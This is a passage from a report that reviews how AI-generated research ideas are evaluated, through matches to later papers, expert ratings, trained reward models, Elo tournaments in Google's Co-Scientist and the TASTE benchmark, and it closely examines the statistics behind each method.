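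The size of the gap depends on the threshold too. At 0.93 nearly every idea matches something, and the literature-based ideas score only 1.1 times as high as the others. At 0.965 they score 3.8 times as high. Jiang chose 0.96 partly because it separates the two sets well. The literature-based ideas were ahead at every threshold tested, so the direction of the result is fairly secure. But SPECTER2 mostly measures similarity of topic, as Jiang acknowledges, and ideas that start from a real paper probably borrow its vocabulary, which may explain some of their advantage.

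The negative correlation with novelty may partly result from the scoring method. Most papers extend earlier work, so an idea far from the literature of 2023 will usually be far from the literature of 2024 too. Even a perfect judge of novelty would then give high ratings to ideas with few matches. A fairer test would compare ideas equally far from the earlier literature. If those the language model rated novel still matched later papers less often, Jiang's explanation would be much more plausible.

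A score based on published work may undervalue ideas that open entirely new directions, a problem Jiang calls *conformity bias*. Jiang considers this an acceptable trade-off because anticipating real research trends is worth measuring even if the score misses something. That seems reasonable for comparing two generators. It is less convincing when the score is used to train generators, as Jiang also suggests, because they could learn to avoid unusual ideas. *GIANTS* (He-Yueya, Singh and colleagues, 2026) already trains a small model to produce ideas that resemble later work. The model receives summaries of two papers and is rewarded for producing an insight similar to that of a later paper that built on both.

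### Broad ideas match more often

A vague idea can resemble many papers without anticipating any of them. Li and colleagues tested for this on 52 machine learning topics. At each of twelve monthly cutoffs, a system proposed five ideas per topic, and a language model compared them with papers from roughly the next four months. The same language model also rated a sample of the ideas for generality, without seeing the later papers. The most general ideas matched later papers 41% of the time, and the most specific 21%.

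This makes it hard to rank generators by their matches. When both worked from a summary of recent papers, Qwen2.5-14B, a small open model, had at least one match in 95% of its sets of five ideas, compared with 76% for OpenAI's GPT-4.1. But Qwen's ideas were also much more general, and Li and colleagues say they can't tell how much of its lead comes from breadth. People also don't agree well on what counts as a match. In an earlier study with eight annotators, agreement was 0.135 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

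Partial resemblance is easy to get. Ajith and colleagues gave models the main references of a real paper and asked for its title and abstract, then had a language model score the similarity from 1 to 10. The best system averaged 5.86, while returning a randomly chosen reference scored 4.31.

### IdeaTaste: the same problems, different approaches

Zhong and colleagues deal with breadth by dividing each idea into parts. Their IdeaTaste benchmark compares more than 90,000 proposals written by six language models with 11,566 papers from 2026. The proposals and papers cover machine learning systems, code generation, world models (learned simulations of an environment) and automated research. The main comparisons use groups of 300.

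*Citation matching* measures how much a proposal and a paper draw on the same sources. If each cites 20 papers and they share 10, they cite 30 different papers between them, so the overlap is 10/30, or 0.33. The score matches each proposal with its closest paper and each paper with its closest proposal, averages the overlaps in each direction, and combines the two averages.

*Idea matching* summarizes each document in five parts: the type of contribution, the problem, the motivation, the approach and the research plan. A language model then compares each 2026 paper with the five proposals most like it and decides which parts agree. Agreement on a part counts for more when papers rarely share it, with a weight of −log₂(p), where p is the fraction of 2026 papers that agree with at least one other 2026 paper on that part. In machine learning systems, 43% of papers share their motivation with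 another paper and 4% share their approach, which gives weights of 1.2 and 4.6. On 40 test pairs, the language model agreed with the majority of three human annotators 87.5% of the time on problems and approaches, but about 70% of the time on motivations and plans.

As a human baseline, Zhong and colleagues scored the 2026 papers against one another. The AI proposals reached about 26% of that level on citations and 18% on ideas. The comparison favors the human papers, because researchers writing in 2026 could read other work from that year, and each paper had thousands of others to match, while a group of AI proposals contained only 300. Some groups were expanded to as many as 17 times that size but still fell well short. The test left out the strongest models of the time, such as Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, so the gap may be smaller for those.

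The following figures are for machine learning systems, with each AI agent assigned a topic. They show the share of 2026 papers that found a match on each part:

| Compared with | Problem | Motivation | Approach | Research plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other 2026 papers | 28.3% | 42.6% | 4.0% | 7.2% |
| Llama 4 Scout's proposals | 10.0% | 20.3% | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash's proposals | 1.8% | 3.0% | 0.1% | 0.04% |

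Zhong and colleagues conclude that AI agents are weakest at turning a recognised problem into a concrete approach. Part of the drop from problems to approaches isn't specific to AI, since human papers rarely share an approach either. But DeepSeek still falls from 6% of the human figure on problems to 2.5% on approaches. Llama shows the pattern less clearly, staying at about a third of the human level on every part across the four areas.

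The directions that proposals take provide better evidence. In a study of automated research, Zhong and colleagues let DeepSeek agents read one another's earlier proposals. Together, the agents covered tasks that account for about 94% of the human work and methods that account for about 91%, but their combinations of task and method accounted for only half of it.

In one example, an agent and a human team started from the same problem. Some language models consist of many small networks called experts and use only a few for each word. On a device with little memory, such a model often has to fetch experts from slow storage. The human team retrained the part of the model that chooses experts, so that it would reuse recent ones. The agent proposed leaving the model unchanged, predicting from the topic of the user's request which experts it would need, and loading them early. IdeaTaste counts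 the agent's proposal as a miss on approach, though both approaches might work.

### Matches, misses and quality

Eleven reviewers rated 192 of the proposals and papers without knowing which were which. Llama 4 Scout, whose proposals matched the most human ideas, got the lowest overall rating, 22.5 out of 100. DeepSeek-V4-Flash matched far fewer and got 46.9, close to the 49.5 for the 2026 papers. These figures are rough, with only 16 proposals per model, but choosing between the two models by resemblance would have favored the one reviewers rated much lower. Llama's proposals may have been vaguer, which would fit what Li and colleagues found.

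The reviewers' ratings also help in judging whether unmatched proposals are overlooked opportunities. Reviewers rated the chance of success at 46.6 for proposals with no human counterpart and 54.2 for those with one. Zhong and colleagues take this as a sign that the unmatched proposals are weaker directions. The gap is some evidence for that, but the overall ratings barely differed (37.9 for unmatched proposals and 39.2 for matched ones), and all of these ratings are forecasts about work that nobody has done. Reviewers rated the 2026 papers without an AI counterpart about as highly as those with one (49.0 and 50.0).

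A model's failure to produce a particular paper's idea is very weak evidence about its ability, because there are so many other ideas it could have had. Wen and colleagues use a game like Twenty Questions to quantify a model's chance of finding a particular idea. The model asks multiple-choice questions about a hidden paper's idea, giving each possible answer a probability p, and a guide who knows the paper picks the right one. That answer adds −log₂(p) bits to the total, so an answer that the model gave a one-in-eight chance adds 3 bits. If the model reaches the idea after K bits in total, its chance of finding the idea without help is at least 2⁻ᴷ.

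The best model, Claude Fable 5.1, needed a median of 69.9 bits on 87 prominent AI papers. This means its chance of arriving at a typical paper's idea is at least about one in a billion trillion, though it could be much higher. Wen and colleagues stress that such a figure doesn't mean a model can't have good ideas. Another model, Claude Opus 5, needed an average of 57 bits to find a paper's general direction and 15 more to find its central mechanism. Fifteen bits corresponds to a chance of about one in 33,000, so even a model that has found the right direction may be unlikely to arrive at the paper's mechanism.

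A high rate of matches shows that a generator can anticipate a field, at least when its ideas are specific and its training data predate the matching papers. That is useful to someone who wants to know where competitors are heading. But in IdeaTaste a weak paper counts as much as a strong one, as Zhong and colleagues acknowledge. If a field spends a year on a fashionable dead end, a generator that predicted it will score well, while a good idea that everyone ignored will score zero. HindSight tries to correct for this by giving more weight to papers that are cited more or appear in prestigious venues, which helps only if better papers are the ones that get cited and accepted there.

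## The view that working scientists should rate the ideas

A specialist who reads a proposal can recognise a good idea even if nobody takes it up. Experts can also rate qualities separately, giving an idea an 8 for novelty and a 3 for feasibility, whereas a citation count merges everything into one number.

Specialists also know things that never get published. Bao and colleagues point out that much of what scientists know about failure is in abandoned notebooks, rejected grant applications and conversations within laboratories. A chemist may know that two other groups tried a reaction and gave up without publishing. A model trained on the literature is unlikely to learn this.

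Choosing the experts is difficult because the people who know most about a question usually have their own ideas about it, while outsiders may not know what has already failed. One large study used independent reviewers, another used the scientists whose papers the ideas came from, and a third used leaders of research groups.

### A blind comparison of human and AI ideas

Si and colleagues paid 49 NLP researchers $300 each to write one idea within ten days, with $1,000 bonuses for the five best. For each human idea, an AI system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet supplied one on the same topic, so neither side could gain by choosing more exciting topics. The system ranked its own ideas, and its top choices formed one set of 49. A member of the team picked a second set of 49 by hand from the system's ideas, 17 of which were also in the first set. Together with the human ideas, this made three sets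 of 49.

The reviewers were 79 researchers, mostly PhD students and postdocs, who didn't know which ideas came from a machine. They wrote 298 reviews at $25 each. These are the average scores out of 10:

| | Human ideas | AI ideas, ranked by the system | AI ideas, picked by a researcher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.84 | 5.64 | 5.81 |
| Excitement | 4.55 | 5.19 | 5.46 |
| Expected effectiveness | 5.13 | 5.47 | 5.55 |
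| Feasibility | 6.61 | 6.34 | 6.44 |
| Overall | 4.68 | 4.85 | 5.34 |

The difference in novelty held up whether the team treated each review, each idea or each reviewer as one data point, but it is modest. If the scores follow bell curves, a randomly chosen novelty rating of a system-ranked AI idea would be higher than one of a human idea about 62% of the time. The AI ideas' slightly lower feasibility scores and the system-ranked ideas' higher overall scores could both be due to chance.

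The human ideas probably weren't the writers' best. In a survey afterwards, 37 of the 49 writers said they had come up with their idea on the spot, and on average they placed it in the top 43% of their past ideas. The AI ideas were the top choices from a large pool, so the study compared typical human ideas with selected AI ideas. The reviewers also judged only the proposals, since nobody carried out the ideas until the later execution study.

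The specialists' written comments give reasons that their scores alone don't. In 80 of the 298 reviews, the reviewer linked to existing papers to argue that the idea wasn't new. One reviewer noticed that an AI idea treated a collection of plain statements as questions and answers. Another pointed out that a proposal involved retraining a model with 176 billion parameters, which few university groups could afford. Reviewers complained that some human ideas were small steps from known methods, though one conceded that such an idea "will probably work".

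The reviewers' comments were informative, but their scores were much less consistent. Agreement between halves of the panel was 56.1%, well below the 71.9% found in the same check on papers about language models submitted to ICLR in 2024. Averages over 49 ideas can still be fairly reliable, so the novelty result is believable. With two to four reviewers per idea, however, the scores are a poor guide to which idea to pursue.

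### Asking the authors of the original papers

Bao and colleagues instead chose raters who had just written a paper on the question. They collected 121,640 preprints (papers posted online without waiting for peer review) in biology, medicine, chemistry and the social sciences. A language model summarised each paper as a puzzle with some background, and a filter removed summaries that gave away the paper's hypotheses. Then 26 language models proposed answers to the remaining puzzles.

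One puzzle was why studies of fruit flies disagree about whether gut bacteria shorten their lives. The authors hypothesized that the bacteria shorten life on a protein-rich diet and lengthen it on a protein-poor one. OpenAI's o4-mini proposed that the bacteria shorten life by speeding up the decline of the gut wall.

Each author received five hypotheses, chosen to be as different from one another as possible. After a short test on the criteria, they rated each one from 1 to 9 on novelty, feasibility, probability of being true, and their willingness to pursue it in a future paper. Of the 112,101 scientists invited, 6,749 took part, and 5,259 of them supplied 25,139 usable sets of ratings. The participants resembled the other scientists in career length, productivity, citations and how much of their past work involved AI, but they may have differed in their opinion of AI.

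All the participants knew that the hypotheses came from AI, and they rated no human hypotheses for comparison. The survey therefore can't show whether AI hypotheses are better or worse than human ones, and a dislike of AI may have lowered some ratings. Comparisons between one scientist's five ratings are more reliable, because the scientist knew that all five hypotheses came from AI.

Those comparisons show that scientists preferred hypotheses like their own. Bao and colleagues measured the resemblance with embeddings, where 1 means identical. An increase of 0.1 in similarity went with 0.34 more points for probability, 0.23 more for feasibility and 0.32 fewer for novelty. A one-point rise in these ratings went with increases in willingness of 0.31, 0.13 and 0.12. The ratings should therefore raise willingness by about

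0.34 × 0.31 + 0.23 × 0.13 − 0.32 × 0.12 ≈ 0.10 points.

But willingness rose by a further 0.13 points that the scientists' ratings of novelty, feasibility and probability don't explain. This is more than half of their preference for familiar hypotheses.

Some of this is reasonable. The scientists had already studied these puzzles, so they often knew which answers their data supported. If a hypothesis resembled one they had tested and confirmed, they were right to call it probable and not very novel. They may also have the equipment and skills to pursue it. But the extra 0.13 points would mislead someone choosing projects for a different laboratory.

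Bao and colleagues interpret the heavy weight on probability as a sign that scientists avoid risk. The weight was greater in biology and medicine (about 0.33) than in the social sciences (0.27), perhaps because failed experiments cost more in the life sciences. But the survey had no scale for importance, so its results can't show whether scientists were avoiding worthwhile risks or saw no reason to pursue unlikely answers to minor questions.

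Senior scientists were less willing than junior scientists to pursue the hypotheses, although both groups rated the hypotheses' novelty, feasibility and probability about the same. Overall, willingness falls by only 0.16 points on the nine-point scale from the least to the most cited scientist in a field. The drop comes mostly from the social sciences, where it is 0.51 points, compared with 0.12 in medicine and 0.06 in biology. Senior scientists may distrust AI or already have enough projects. The survey can't separate these explanations, but either would make their willingness a poor measure of an idea's value.

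### Hypotheses that predict no effect

Bao and colleagues also compared what people and models propose. They looked for *substantive null hypotheses*, in which the researcher expects to find no effect. This differs from the formal null hypothesis of a statistical test, which researchers usually hope to reject.

In one example, the puzzle is how the mix of political views in people's social media feeds over six months affects their feelings towards the opposing party. The human authors predicted that changing the mix would make no difference, because partisan dislike comes from stable identities. GPT-4o predicted that seeing more opposing views would reduce dislike. OpenAI's o3 predicted that it would reduce dislike among weak partisans and increase it among strong ones.

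Human authors proposed a substantive null in 0.8% of papers, while nearly all the models did so in fewer than 0.4% of cases. In 90.6% of the cases where the authors proposed one, none of the 26 models did. Neither giving the models a paper's full introduction nor letting them search the web closed the gap. The most likely explanation is that journals publish few null results, so few appear in the models' training data. Training models to please users could also contribute, but models without that training didn't consistently propose more nulls.

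The rates are so low that the gap is only a few papers per thousand. The comparison also favours the authors, who may have had early results when they chose their hypothesis, or written it after seeing the data. Still, a claim that something has no effect can be valuable when most of a field believes it has one, and raters can't choose a hypothesis that no model generates.

The team then looked for a similar pattern in 38.9 million papers in medicine and the social sciences from 2010 to 2025. The share of abstracts without any null statement had been falling, which may reflect reforms such as registering study plans in advance. But it rose in both fields after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, and rose more in medicine, where researchers use AI more. The timing is consistent with AI discouraging null hypotheses but doesn't establish that it does, because researchers may have moved to topics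 with large datasets, where null results are rarer. When the team had an LLM polish 100,000 abstracts from 2019, the share of null statements stayed the same, so polishing by AI probably doesn't fully explain the rise.

### What "interesting" measures

In *Generating Interesting Scientific Ideas using Knowledge Graphs and LLMs*, Gu and Krenn (2024) asked a simpler question of raters who were more senior. The final version of their study appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in November 2026. Their system, SciMuse, gives GPT-4 the titles of two researchers' recent papers and uses it to generate ideas for joint projects. Some versions also give it a pair of scientific concepts, one from each researcher's work, taken from a network built from 58 million papers.

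The raters led research groups at the Max Planck Society, a large German research organisation. Of the 267 group leaders invited, 110 took part, and 104 of them worked in the natural sciences. Each received 48 ideas to rate from 1 ("not interesting") to 5 ("very interesting"). Together they rated 4,451 ideas, and the average rating was 2.40. They gave 24.9% of the ideas a 4 or 5 and 36.7% a 1, which was the most common rating.

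Gu and Krenn define interest as enough curiosity to make an idea worth further thought or discussion. A high rating doesn't mean the scientist would pursue the idea, or thinks it true, important or feasible. An idea can be important but obvious, or fascinating but impossible to test with current equipment. The dream-reading wristwatch from earlier in this report might get a 5, and the study of plastic blood tubes a 1. Interest ratings are therefore useful for deciding which ideas deserve a closer look, but much less useful for deciding which to fund.

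Group leaders also gave lower ratings when the proposed collaborator worked in a more distant field (a correlation of −0.22). This could mean that interdisciplinary ideas are less interesting, or equally that people prefer ideas close to their own work, as in the survey by Bao and colleagues. Gu and Krenn can't tell which, because every rater was also one of the two proposed collaborators.

In the same study, predicted citations did not help find ideas that these scientists wanted to think about. For a third of the ideas, Gu and Krenn gave GPT-4 concept pairs that their earlier forecasting method predicted would be highly cited. For another third they gave it random pairs, and for the rest they gave it no concepts. The average ratings were 2.35 for the pairs with high predicted citations, 2.45 for the random pairs and 2.41 for the ideas without concepts, though the difference between the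 first two is only on the edge of statistical significance. Pairs that included heavily cited concepts tended to have higher predicted citations but lower interest ratings. Group leaders may find popular topics stale, or may see less room for their own group in a crowded area.

A small blind comparison of AI and human ideas was inconclusive. Seven PhD students wrote 148 ideas for six of the group leaders, with ten minutes per idea and no internet. The leaders gave a 4 or 5 to 29.1% of the students' ideas, 25.0% of GPT-4's and 32.5% of the newer GPT-5.2's. Chance could explain these differences, and ten minutes is too short for a fair test of a researcher's imagination.

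### Training a model on the ratings

Expert time is scarce, so both teams tested whether a model could predict the ratings. Gu and Krenn trained a small neural network on data about the concepts, such as how often papers mention them, but not on the text of the ideas. The network ranked an idea rated 4 or 5 above a lower-rated one about 63% of the time, compared with 67% for GPT-4o, which was given the text. About half of the network's top five ideas were ones that the experts had rated 4 or 5, roughly twice the share among all the ideas. Because the network did this without the text, the result suggests that interest depends a good deal on the topic and less on the details of the plan.

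Bao and colleagues had three language models rate hypotheses with the same instructions as the scientists. No model's ratings correlated above 0.35 with the experts' on any quality. The models rated nearly everything in the upper middle of the scale, including ideas that the experts rated harshly, and encouraging them to use extreme scores helped little. They also rated AI hypotheses as more novel than human ones, by 7.30 to 6.20 for DeepSeek R1. Bao and colleagues treat this as a bias. It might be one, but no expert in their survey rated the human hypotheses, and the blind reviewers in the 2024 study also found AI ideas more novel.

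The team then trained its own judge, a reward model built on Qwen3-14B, an open model with 14 billion parameters. It gives each hypothesis h a score r(h) for each quality, and the difference between two scores determines the predicted chance that a scientist will prefer a to b:

P(a preferred to b) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(a) − r(b))))

If a scores 2 and b scores 1, the predicted chance is 73%. Training adjusts the scores until the predictions fit the scientists' preferences. It can also push the scores further apart for pairs that a scientist rated very differently, so a pair rated 9 and 2 affects the model more than a pair rated 6 and 5.

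These are pairwise accuracies on preferences that the team kept out of training. The biology and social science models were tested only in their own fields, and the other judges on all fields:

| Judge | Novelty | Feasibility | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model trained on biology ratings | 69% | 62% | 67% |
| Reward model trained on social science ratings | 64% | 62% | 67% |
| o4-mini Deep Research, comparing two hypotheses directly | 61% | 59% | 61% |
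| DeepSeek R1, comparing directly | 55% | 56% | 60% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, comparing directly | 53% | 58% | 60% |
| Skywork, a general-purpose reward model | 49% | 53% | 55% |

Bao and colleagues report an average improvement of 14 percentage points over the strongest existing judges, but that figure excludes direct comparisons between two hypotheses. When language models rate two hypotheses one at a time, they often give both the same score, which counts as a wrong answer. The biology model leads o4-mini's direct comparisons by only 3 to 8 points. The team discounts direct comparisons because the models' answers changed when it reworded the question, which is a fair objection. All three language models date from 2025, so these results are weak evidence about current ones.

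A model can learn something from expert ratings, but part of what it learns may be the preference for familiar ideas. The reward model's input includes the scientist's own hypotheses, to represent that person's point of view. Scientists rated hypotheses similar to their own as more probable and less novel, so the model could get many pairs right just by checking which hypothesis is closer to the scientist's own. A test without that information would show how much the model has learned about the hypotheses being rated.

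### What 61% agreement means for a judge

Bao and colleagues say that their reward model exceeds the agreement between human reviewers, which they put at 61.0%. They calculated this figure from the reviews of 26,731 papers submitted to 46 conferences. It measures how often two papers' second reviewers ranked them in the same order as their first reviewers did. For example, if the first reviewers gave paper A a 7 and paper B a 5, the second reviewers agreed if they also scored A above B.

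The four reviewers in such a comparison are generally different people, and some are harsher than others. If paper A's second reviewer is strict and paper B's is generous, the order can flip even when everyone has the same opinion of the papers. In the survey, one scientist rated both hypotheses, so differences in harshness can't affect the order, and the preferences should be easier to predict. The reviewers were also judging finished papers, many of them at AI conferences, while the scientists were judging hypotheses in other fields. The reward model's lead therefore doesn't show that it predicts a scientist's preferences better than a colleague would. To test that, a second scientist would have to rate the same hypotheses.

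The figure is more useful as a guide to what scores are possible. If every pair has a right answer and reviewers judge independently, as in the earlier example, 61% agreement means that each reviewer is right about 73% of the time. Even a judge who always picked the better paper would then match a single reviewer on only about 73% of pairs, so a score of 67% against one person's preferences could be close to the maximum. The language models' correlation of 0.35 also seems less weak, because on random pairs it corresponds to an accuracy of about 61%, the same as the agreement between reviewers.

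If a judge's mistakes are also independent of the reviewers' mistakes, one can work out how often it is actually right. A judge that is right with probability t matches a reviewer when both are right or both are wrong, so a score of 67% means

0.734t + 0.266(1 − t) = 0.67, which gives t ≈ 0.86.

A model trained on experts' ratings will probably learn the mistakes that experts share. If it does, its score against expert labels partly measures how well it repeats those mistakes, so a high score does not show whether the model recognises good ideas or has only learned what experts tend to like.

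Under the same assumptions, the majority of three independent reviewers would pick the better paper about 83% of the time, and the majority of five about 88%. Ideas are probably harder to judge than papers, so they would need larger panels. In the 2024 study, the AI system produced roughly 200 distinct ideas on one topic. Even five reviewers per idea would mean 1,000 reviews, which at that study's rates would cost $25,000 and take more than 500 hours.

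Averaging a panel's ratings also doesn't remove a preference that all its members share. If the reviewers come from different specialties, their preferences for ideas close to their own work should partly cancel out. A general preference for safe hypotheses over surprising ones would remain however many reviewers took part.

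## Choosing between two ideas: preference and tournaments

Experts' scores differ partly because some reviewers are stricter than others. Asking one person which of two ideas is better avoids this problem. It also helps with judges who give nearly everything a 6 or a 7, because they have to pick one.

Unlike scores, a choice between two ideas doesn't show whether either is worth pursuing or how much better one is than the other. The number of possible comparisons also grows quickly with the number of ideas. With 200 ideas there are 19,900 pairs, so in practice a ranking has to come from a small share of them.

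### From choices to ratings

The standard way to turn choices into a ranking is the Bradley–Terry model, which Bao and colleagues also used for their reward model. Each idea i has a strength rᵢ, and only the difference in strength matters:

P(i beats j) = σ(rᵢ − rⱼ), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

A computer estimates the strengths that make the results most likely. These strengths can rank ideas that were never compared directly. If A is 1 point stronger than B, and B is 1 point stronger than C, A should beat C 88% of the time.

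Elo ratings, which come from chess, use the same curve on a different scale and change after every match:

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(Rᵢ − Rⱼ)/400))

new Rᵢ = old Rᵢ + K × (S − P)

Here S is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and K sets how far one result can move a rating. Suppose two ideas have ratings of 1,400 and 1,200. The formula gives the higher-rated idea a 76% chance of winning. If K is 32, a common value in chess, a win for that idea changes the ratings to about 1,408 and 1,192. An upset changes them to about 1,376 and 1,224, a shift about three times as large, because the formula gave it only a 24% chance.

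Like the win rates that Tong and colleagues used as rewards, Elo ratings are only relative. The winner gains as many points as its opponent loses, so the average rating never changes.

Both methods also assume that a single strength explains every result, which may not hold if ideas have several qualities. Suppose a judge prefers whichever idea is better on at least two of these three:

| Idea | Novelty | Feasibility | Importance |
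|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| C | 2 | 1 | 3 |

Suppose a judge always prefers idea B to A, C to B, and A to C. If the judge compares each pair equally often, the best-fitting strengths are all equal, so the model predicts an even chance in every match even though the judge's choices are completely predictable.

Ratings based on few matches are also rough. *AInstein* (2025), a test of whether language models can solve research problems from memory, calculated Elo ratings from two separate sets of human choices. Both sets put a system built on GPT-OSS-120B above one built on Mistral, but the ratings from one set (1,119 and 939) imply that the first system wins 74% of the time, while those from the other (1,046 and 1,020) imply 54%.

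Elo can rank whole systems as well as single ideas. *OmniScientist* (2025) describes ScienceArena, a website where PhD students and faculty vote between answers from AI research systems. The votes determine each system's place on a leaderboard.

### The tournament inside Co-Scientist

Google's Co-Scientist uses Elo ratings to decide which ideas to develop further. *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, 2025) describes the system and was first released as a preprint, then published in *Nature* in May 2026. A scientist writes a research goal in ordinary language, such as finding an existing drug that might treat a form of leukaemia. Several agents then work on the goal, all running on Google's language model Gemini 2.0 but with different instructions. One searches the literature and proposes hypotheses, another reviews them for errors and novelty,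 and a third runs the tournament.

Every new hypothesis starts with a rating of 1,200. When two highly rated hypotheses are paired, the ranking agent simulates a scientific debate over several turns about their novelty, correctness and testability, then picks a winner. It compares lower-rated hypotheses in a single turn. Gemini therefore generates both the debate and the verdict, and usually the hypotheses too. The system tends to pair similar hypotheses and gives priority to new and highly rated ones.

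The results then influence what the system generates next. One agent writes new hypotheses by combining the top-rated ones, simplifying them, filling gaps in their reasoning, or deliberately moving away from them. Each new version is added alongside the existing hypotheses and has to win its own matches, so a bad revision can't displace a good original. Another agent summarises patterns in past debates and reviews and adds the summary to the other agents' instructions. Scientists can also enter their own hypotheses or reviews, and they receive a ranked list at the end.

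### What a high rating predicts

Gottweis and colleagues ran the system on 203 research goals and found that the best hypotheses from late in a run were rated higher than the best early ones. On 15 goals set by biomedical experts, its hypotheses were eventually rated higher than the experts' own best guesses. But all these ratings came from Gemini, and the agents that wrote the later hypotheses had feedback on what had won before. The ratings may therefore have risen because the hypotheses improved or because they became better suited to the judge. Gottweis and colleagues acknowledge that the ratings aren't based on independent ground truth.

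The clearest evidence that ratings track correctness comes from GPQA, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. The team gave Co-Scientist each question as a research goal and grouped its answers by rating. Higher-rated answers were right more often, and the top-rated answer to each question was right 78.4% of the time. Differences in difficulty between questions don't seem to explain this, because higher-ranked answers to the same question were also more accurate on average. However, the judge may be able to work out or remember the known answer to a GPQA question, and open research questions have no known answer.

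In a second test, closer to real research, the team asked the system to rediscover the hypotheses of 200 recent biology preprints without access to the papers. The reviewing agent scored a correct hypothesis above an incorrect one only 52% of the time, or 60% with guidance from earlier debates and reviews. On GPQA, the figure was about 63% for both kinds of review. These are review scores, not tournament ratings, but they suggest that Gemini judged research hypotheses less well than the GPQA results imply.

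Experts also ranked Co-Scientist's output against that of three other AI systems on 11 of the 15 goals, without knowing which system had produced what. Co-Scientist had the best average rank, 2.36, where 1 is best and 4 is worst. Random ordering would give an average of 2.5, so with only 11 goals this is very weak evidence that experts preferred it.

The laboratory results are more encouraging. Cancer specialists reviewed 30 top-ranked drug candidates for leukaemia and chose five, three of which reduced the survival of leukaemia cells. The team then asked for drugs without earlier laboratory evidence against this leukaemia. Experts again chose three for testing, and one, KIRA6, worked. It inhibited one type of leukaemia cell at an eighteenth of the dose that inhibited non-cancerous cells, but two other types needed a higher dose than non-cancerous cells did. In separate work on liver scarring,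 experts selected three top-ranked drug targets, and drugs aimed at two of them worked in lab-grown liver tissue.

All these candidates ranked near the top, and experts then chose among them. The experiments therefore can't show whether highly rated hypotheses do better than low-rated ones, or how much of the success came from the experts. The most direct link between a rating and a finding is a single, impressive case from microbiology. Co-Scientist's top-ranked explanation of how certain pieces of DNA spread between bacterial species matched a result that a laboratory had found but not yet published.

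### Comparing models' choices with researchers'

Testing an AI judge against people requires knowing which idea people prefer. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) is such a test for AI safety, the study of how to prevent harm from AI systems. It comes from Anthropic, which makes Claude.

The team started with 93 proposals that researchers had written for a four-month fellowship. Claude Opus 4.6 inferred questions that might have motivated them, and the team ended up with 45 questions, including some it wrote itself. Claude wrote 80 new proposals for each question. Several rounds of selection, based partly on resemblance to the human-written proposals, reduced these to three per question, or 135 in total, each roughly 280 words long.

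Ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience judged the proposals, and four of them saw each question. They gave each proposal an overall score from 1 (a typical LLM idea) to 5 (the level of a full-time safety researcher), and reported weak, medium or strong confidence for each question. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. They had about six minutes per proposal for individual rating and four for discussion. The models later receive proposals in pairs, but the human preferences come from these scores, so a proposal with a 4 counts as preferred to one with a 2.

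The team then checked how often a researcher's preference matched those of the two researchers in the other discussion pair. For proposals that answered the same question, the results were:

| Confidence | Before discussion | After discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| All levels together | 53% | 49% |

Baig and colleagues emphasise the rise from 53% to 68%, which required both discussion and strong confidence. Discussion alone didn't help, since agreement across all confidence levels fell slightly. The 68% comes from only about 60 comparisons, so the difference between it and the 59% for confident judgements before discussion could be due to chance. There is some evidence that discussion helped the confident researchers, because averaging their earlier scores with their partners' gave only 57%.

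The recorded discussions suggest why agreement was so low. Of 129 disagreements, 17% arose mainly because someone had misread the proposal, and 9% because someone didn't know about relevant earlier work. Discussion can fix both problems. But in 23% the main cause was that the researchers had different expectations about the facts, such as how well a technique would work, and in 21% it was that they gave different weights to importance, feasibility and novelty. A few minutes of conversation may not settle those disagreements.

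### What the filtering does

For the final test, the team used pairs in which the same researcher had scored both proposals with strong confidence after discussion and the scores differed by at least two points. The two proposals could answer different questions. This left 166 pairs, and limiting each proposal to ten appearances reduced these to 92, drawn from 50 proposals.

Baig and colleagues estimate that other researchers agree with the final labels 77% of the time. Often no other researcher had scored both proposals in a pair, so the team took each proposal's score from someone in the other discussion pair, sometimes a different person for each proposal, and checked which score was higher. On the 50 pairs where one other researcher had scored both proposals, agreement was 83%. The higher figure is consistent with some researchers being stricter than others, which would make scores from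 different people harder to compare.

Filtering makes the labels more reliable by dropping cases where experts were unsure or saw little difference. After discussion, experts gave 353 preferences between proposals for the same question. Only 65 came with strong confidence, and only 19 of those also had a two-point gap. TASTE therefore tests models on clear cases. Someone choosing between several promising proposals will often face unclear cases, on which the researchers agreed about as often as they would have by chance.

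The labels also depend heavily on a few people and proposals. One researcher supplied 38 of the 92 labels, and four proposals appear in 40 of the pairs. Without those proposals, estimated human agreement falls to about 70%.

### How the models scored

The team tested 19 models, each at its highest available reasoning setting. The newest was Claude Opus 5, from July 2026. These are some of the results:

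| Judge | Agreement with the labels |
|---|---|
| Other researchers (estimate) | 77% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 60% |
| Kimi K3 | 59% |
| Grok 4.5 | 58% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 51% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 48% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 41% |

The 19 models scored 52% on average, and each score has a margin of error of about 10 points. If 19 models guessed independently on 92 pairs, one would expect the best to score about 60% and the worst about 40%, which is almost exactly the range Baig and colleagues found. The ranking of the models therefore means little, and chance may explain why Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, scored higher than the much more capable Opus 5.

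Fable 5 may still have some real ability. Its score rose from 48% to 60% as it used more reasoning, and it scored 62% on the pairs without the four most frequent proposals. It did almost as well when it rated proposals one at a time (58%), so seeing two together gave it little advantage.

The comparison with the researchers isn't quite fair to the models, because each researcher had a partner to discuss the proposals with and the models didn't. The models might also have needed more information about what the researchers valued. When the team added examples of the researchers' judgements on other proposals, Kimi K3's score rose to 66%, but Opus 5's fell to 41%. The models' explanations often relied on simple clues, such as which techniques a researcher liked.

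Baig and colleagues also asked five models to judge which proposal in each pair was more important, more feasible or more novel. The models' own preferences correlated strongly with their judgements of importance (0.56 to 0.83), but those judgements correlated only weakly with the researchers' preferences (0.07 to 0.23). The models' judgements of novelty correlated better with the researchers' preferences (0.36 to 0.51), but hardly at all with the models' own. So the models could partly identify a quality that these researchers seemed to favour, but it had little effect on which proposals the models preferred.

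### Order effects and the pull of the prompt

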